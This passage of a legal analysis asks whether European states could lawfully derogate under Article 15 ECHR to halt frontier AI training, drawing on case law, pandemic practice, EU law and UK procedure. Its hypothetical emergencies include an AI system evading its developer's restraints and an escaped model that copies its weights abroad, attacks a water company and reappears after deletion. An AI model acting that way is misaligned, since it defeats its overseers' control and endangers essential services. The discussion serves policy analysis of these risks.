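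Even in an emergency, a state can't derogate from the right to life (except for deaths from lawful acts of war), the bans on torture and slavery, or the rule against punishing people for acts that were not crimes at the time. So a government that banned frontier development couldn't prosecute researchers for a training run they had finished before the ban. It also couldn't use a derogation to escape its duty to protect people's lives from a dangerous model.

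Article 15 allows states to derogate from freedom of expression and the right to property, and states have derogated from both. The Council of Europe's *Informal Chronology of Derogations under Article 15 of the Convention* (2022) shows that Georgia derogated from the right to property and freedom of movement for about two weeks in March 2006, during an outbreak of bird flu. Armenia's and Azerbaijan's derogations covered both property and expression when the two countries went to war in September 2020. Moldova's derogation in late 2021, during a gas shortage, covered expression.

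Courts can still review what a government does under a derogation. The Strasbourg court asks, for example, whether ordinary laws would have been enough, whether the measure is a genuine response to the emergency, and what safeguards exist against abuse. In *Pişkin v Turkey* (2020), it accepted that Turkey could use a simplified procedure to dismiss public employees who had clearly taken part in the 2016 coup attempt, but it ruled against Turkey because Turkish courts had not properly examined the dismissed employee's arguments. A developer could therefore expect a real court hearing even during an emergency, although perhaps only after it had stopped training.

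A derogation also applies only in the territory it covers. Turkey could not rely on a derogation for its south-east to justify detaining members of parliament in Ankara. Likewise, a derogation limited to one region would not cover an order against a data centre in another.

### How serious the emergency must be

The Strasbourg court first defined a public emergency in *Lawless v Ireland (No 3)* (1961). Ireland had held Gerard Lawless, a suspected member of the Irish Republican Army, for five months without trial. The court described such an emergency as "an exceptional situation of crisis or emergency which affects the whole population" and threatens the organised life of the community.

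Ireland met this test because a secret army, the IRA, was operating on its territory and carrying out attacks across the border in Northern Ireland, and because the violence had increased alarmingly over the previous months. The court reached this conclusion even though Ireland's public institutions were still working more or less normally. It also accepted that ordinary criminal trials were not enough, partly because the authorities had great difficulty gathering evidence against IRA members.

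The *Greek Case* (1969) shows a government failing the test. A group of army officers seized power in Greece on 21 April 1967, suspended many rights, and said that communists had been about to take over. Denmark, Norway, Sweden and the Netherlands complained to the European Commission of Human Rights, a body that then examined cases before they could reach the court. A group of its members heard witnesses and wrote a report, which the Council of Europe has published as *Denmark v Greece I*. They identified four features of a public emergency:

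1. It is actual or imminent.
2. Its effects involve the whole nation.
3. It threatens the continuance of the community's organised life.
4. It is exceptional, in that the normal restrictions the Convention allows for safety, health and order are plainly inadequate.

The Greek government had to prove that these conditions existed but could not. Investigators had found only negligible stores of weapons. Of 23 strikes in the months before the coup, eight lasted four hours or less and only two lasted more than two days. Police had cleared occupied university buildings in Salonica "in a few minutes", without help from the army. The overthrown prime minister and his ministers for defence and public order testified that there had been no emergency. According to the report, the new rulers had full access to secret files but still produced very little evidence.

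In later cases, the court relaxed the requirement that an emergency affect the whole nation, accepting that violence in Northern Ireland alone could qualify. But it still rejects weak claims. In *Dareskizb v Armenia* (2021), a newspaper publisher complained that it could not print during a state of emergency declared after protests over an election turned violent. The court held that Armenia had not shown a threat to the life of the nation, so it did not need to consider whether the press restrictions were strictly required.

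### Detention without trial in Britain

After al-Qaeda's attacks on the United States on 11 September 2001, the British government asked Parliament for power to detain foreign terrorism suspects indefinitely without trial when it could not deport them because they might be tortured at home. The Convention did not allow such detention, so the United Kingdom derogated from the right to liberty. No other member state derogated in response to the threat from al-Qaeda.

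In 2004 the House of Lords accepted by eight votes to one that there was a public emergency. Lord Hope thought an attack could not yet be called imminent, but he agreed because he considered the threat itself an emergency and thought terrorists would probably strike without warning. Lord Hoffmann dissented. He said the real threat to the life of the nation came "not from terrorism but from laws such as these". He accepted that terrorists might kill many people, but thought they could not destroy Britain's institutions or its existence as a civil community.

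The majority still found the detentions disproportionate, mainly for three reasons. The law left out British suspects, although the evidence showed they were dangerous too. It let foreign suspects leave and carry on their activities abroad, and two did leave, for Morocco and France. It was also broad enough to cover supporters of groups that had nothing to do with the emergency.

The suspects then applied to the European Court of Human Rights because the British ruling could not free them. In *Case of A. and Others v. the United Kingdom* (2009), the court agreed with the House of Lords on both points. It held that a state does not have to "wait for disaster to strike" before acting. It said judges should mainly consider what the government knew when it derogated, but noted that the London bombings of July 2005 had since shown the danger to be real. It found the detentions disproportionate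 because they discriminated without justification between foreigners and British citizens.

A halting order could fail for similar reasons. If a government stopped only foreign-owned developers while domestic ones trained similar models, it would repeat the central mistake of the British law. An order that let every developer move its training run abroad would resemble the rule that let suspects leave the country. The comparison has limits, because judges protect personal liberty more strictly than the use of computer chips, and a government usually has no power to stop training in other countries.

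The court also rejected the argument that a public emergency must be temporary. The emergency in Northern Ireland had lasted for many years. The article *Derogations from the European Convention on Human Rights* criticises states for misusing Article 15 by derogating for long periods over entrenched problems. AI could easily become another such problem. The ability to build dangerous models will not disappear after 90 days, so a government could always say that the emergency continues.

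### What states did during the pandemic

The Council of Europe's *Derogations Covid-19* (2023) lists ten states that derogated because of COVID-19: Albania, Armenia, Estonia, Georgia, Latvia, Moldova, North Macedonia, Romania, San Marino and Serbia. The other 37 member states at the time did not, including France, Germany, Italy, Spain and the United Kingdom, although all five closed restaurants and many shops.

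Of the ten states that derogated, only Albania, Estonia and Georgia said that they were derogating from the right to property, and four did not say which rights they meant. Most of the derogations ended within months, but Georgia kept extending its own until the end of 2022.

Whether states needed to derogate was disputed from the start. Agence Europe's *COVID-19, emergency measures taken do not require activation of derogation from ECHR* (2020) reported that five states had derogated by 20 March. Greene (2020) argued that the pandemic was close to an ideal case for Article 15. He warned that people might come to see exceptional powers as normal if governments used them without derogating. In his view, a derogation marks the restrictions as exceptional and requires the state to say when they end.

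The court has had little reason to settle the dispute, because it considers a derogation only if the ordinary rules do not already justify the measure. In *Terheş v Romania* (2021), a man complained that Romania's lockdown had deprived him of his liberty. The court found that it had not, so it did not need to examine the country's derogation.

Not derogating carried some risk. In 2022 a chamber of the Strasbourg court ruled against Switzerland over a ban on public gatherings early in the pandemic. It noted that Switzerland had not derogated and so had to comply with the Convention in full. The Grand Chamber set that ruling aside in 2023 because the trade union association that brought the case should have gone to the Swiss courts first.

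The pandemic is a useful precedent for a temporary general suspension of AI training. Dozens of governments closed whole industries for weeks under the ordinary limits on property rights, and the German rulings on hotels and hairdressers show that owners could lose in court even without full compensation. But the decision of 37 states not to derogate shows only that they thought the ordinary limits were enough, and judges did not approve every closure.

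### Three AI emergencies

Suppose a leading developer reports that AI agents now do nearly all of its research, and a government institute warns that people may soon lose control of the resulting models. The government wants to derogate before it suspends training. The derogation would probably fail today. Agents are quickly getting better at research, but electricity, hospitals and elections all work as usual, and nobody has shown that they are about to stop working.

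The government would reply that it need not wait for disaster before derogating. But its case would be weaker than Britain's in 2001, when al-Qaeda had just killed nearly 3,000 people, intended to kill more, and had supporters in Britain. An automated laboratory is evidence that AI is developing faster, but it isn't evidence of an imminent attack. The developer could also call witnesses to dispute the emergency, as ministers did in the Greek case, since METR rated the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's July models as low.

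A government would need evidence of a much more specific threat to justify a derogation under Article 15. For example, it could have test results, confirmed by outside experts, showing that a particular AI system can take control of essential services and has repeatedly evaded its developer's attempts to restrain it. The government would also have to explain why inspections or an ordinary suspension would come too late. Evidence of a general rise in AI capabilities would not be enough, even if the trend were alarming.

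An escaped model is a harder case. The incidents of 2026 would not have qualified as a public emergency, because they affected only a few organisations and did not threaten the life of the nation. But if a model copied its own weights to servers in several countries, broke into a water company's systems, and reappeared each time someone deleted it, the situation would be a little like the one in *Lawless*, where a hidden organisation operated partly across a border while the state was still functioning.

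The government could meet the threshold here if it had evidence that copies are still running, that they can seriously damage essential services, and that attempts to remove them have failed. Server logs, reports from the companies attacked and tests on a captured copy could help show this. The case would be much weaker if the model were idle on a stolen server, unless tests showed that it was likely to attack.

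Even then, the government could take only measures that were strictly required. Stopping every training run in the country would not remove copies that had already escaped. The government could more easily justify disconnecting the servers where the model runs and ordering its developer to stop training its successor. A general suspension would be strictly required only if other developers' models were likely to escape in the same way and milder security rules could not prevent it.

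The clearest emergency is an attack in progress. Few judges would doubt that the life of the nation is under threat if AI agents have cut off electricity in several regions, hospitals are turning patients away and card payments have failed. Scale and duration still matter. Neither Spain nor Portugal derogated from the Convention in April 2025, when almost all of the mainland of both countries lost power for much of a day.

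To establish the emergency, the government would need to show only the damage and the danger of more, whatever the cause. To justify an order halting AI development, it would also have to show that the development is connected to the attack. Investigators might, for example, trace the agents to a particular data centre or find that they depend on a model that a developer is still training. If a hostile state is running the agents on its own computers, suspending training in Europe would not help restore the electricity.

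The Strasbourg court requires a sufficient link between a measure and the emergency used to justify it. In *Vedat Şorli v Turkey* (2021), Turkey cited its derogation after the attempted coup in the case of a man convicted of insulting the president on Facebook. Turkey lost because the conviction was not sufficiently linked to the emergency.

### Why a derogation may add little

Derogations matter most for rights whose exceptions the Convention lists exhaustively. The right to liberty is the best example, because a state may detain people only on the listed grounds, which do not include holding suspects without charge to prevent terrorism. In *A. and Others*, the European Court of Human Rights refused to add a general exception for public safety, so the government could not win without a valid derogation.

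The Convention already lets states restrict property and expression for broad public purposes, so a court that considers a 90-day suspension proportionate does not need to examine the derogation. If ordinary restrictions are enough to deal with the danger, the situation lacks the fourth feature of an emergency listed in the *Greek Case*, and there may be no public emergency in the legal sense.

The EU is not a party to the Convention, so it can't use Article 15. The Charter has no similar clause. The Charter's official explanations, in the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights' *Article 52*, preserve only the member states' ability to derogate from the Convention when they act on national defence in war or on law and order. If the EU suspended frontier training during an attack, it would still have to satisfy Article 52(1) of the Charter. Judges could take the emergency into account when assessing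 whether the suspension was necessary and proportionate.

A derogation would strengthen a member state's defence before the European Court of Human Rights, but a developer could still rely on the EU Charter wherever EU law governs the order to halt development. The derogation would not affect a claim under Article 16 of the Charter, because the freedom to conduct a business has no counterpart in the Convention. The Court of Justice has not settled whether a derogation would also limit the Charter right to property. The state could argue that the Charter right narrows along with the Convention right, and the developer could reply that EU law may give more protection.

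The state might instead rely on Article 72 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, which preserves its responsibilities for law and order, or Article 347, which deals with serious internal disturbances. The Court of Justice interprets such exceptions narrowly. In 2022 it ruled that Lithuania could not use Article 72 to prevent most people who had crossed irregularly from Belarus from applying for asylum, even though Lithuania had declared a state of emergency.

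### The case for derogating in the first days

The best argument for a derogation is that it gives a government more latitude when it has to act within hours. The European Court of Human Rights accepts that national authorities are better placed than international judges to decide whether an emergency exists and how far they must go to end it. It also allows a state to add safeguards as the situation becomes clearer, rather than expecting all of them at once.

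Suppose a government orders every large data centre to disconnect tonight because one of them is directing an attack and the government does not know which. It has held no hearings, written no exemption for safety research and set up no hardship fund. Under the ordinary test, a court might find the order too broad. A derogation would give the government a second defence. It would be even more useful if the police also had to detain an engineer without charge, which the ordinary rules do not allow.

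This advantage shrinks quickly. Once investigators have identified the data centre, the other centres should be able to reconnect. The court applies the "strictly required" test more stringently as an emergency eases, and it expects the state to keep reviewing whether its measures are still necessary. By the end of a first 90-day suspension, a government would have had time to arrange inspections and exemptions, and would struggle to justify not having done so.

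A derogation would give a state almost no help in defending a permanent ban with forfeiture. The state has to tell the Council of Europe when its emergency measures have ended, but a permanent ban is not meant to end. Destroying model weights would also be hard to justify, because it is irreversible and the government can usually control the immediate danger by seizing the weights or taking them offline. The government would have a better argument for destroying copies of a model that keeps escaping.

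Governments can also use emergency powers for purposes other than the original one. After the terrorist attacks in Paris in November 2015, French authorities used emergency legislation to confine to their homes people they suspected of planning violence at a climate summit. A government with emergency powers over data centres might use them against a company it disliked. Judges can prevent this only if the derogation and the law behind it define the danger narrowly.

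### The British procedure

In the United Kingdom, a derogation limits Convention rights in the national courts only if a minister designates it by an order under section 14 of the Human Rights Act 1998; notifying the Council of Europe is not enough. The minister can make this order before the country formally derogates, so a government can prepare for both steps on the same day.

The order lapses after 40 days unless both Houses of Parliament approve it. The 40 days exclude any period when both Houses are adjourned for more than four days, so an order made just before a six-week summer recess could last about 82 days without a vote, nearly as long as a 90-day suspension of AI training. If both Houses approve the order, the designation lasts for five years, and the minister can extend it for another five. If the order lapses, whatever the government did in reliance on it remains valid, and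 the minister can make a new one.

Designation gives the government no power to stop AI training. The government needs an Act of Parliament to do that, such as one based on the ControlAI draft. In a severe emergency, it could also use the Civil Contingencies Act 2004, which allows temporary regulations that confiscate or destroy property, with or without compensation. Parliament must approve the regulations within seven days of receiving them, and they last at most 30 days unless the government makes new ones.

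British judges can't quash an Act of Parliament, but they can quash a designation order, as the House of Lords did in the 2004 detention case. A developer that challenged a halting order could therefore challenge the derogation as well. If the challenge to the derogation succeeded, the developer's ordinary Convention rights would apply again in full, and the government would have to defend the halting order under the normal proportionality test.
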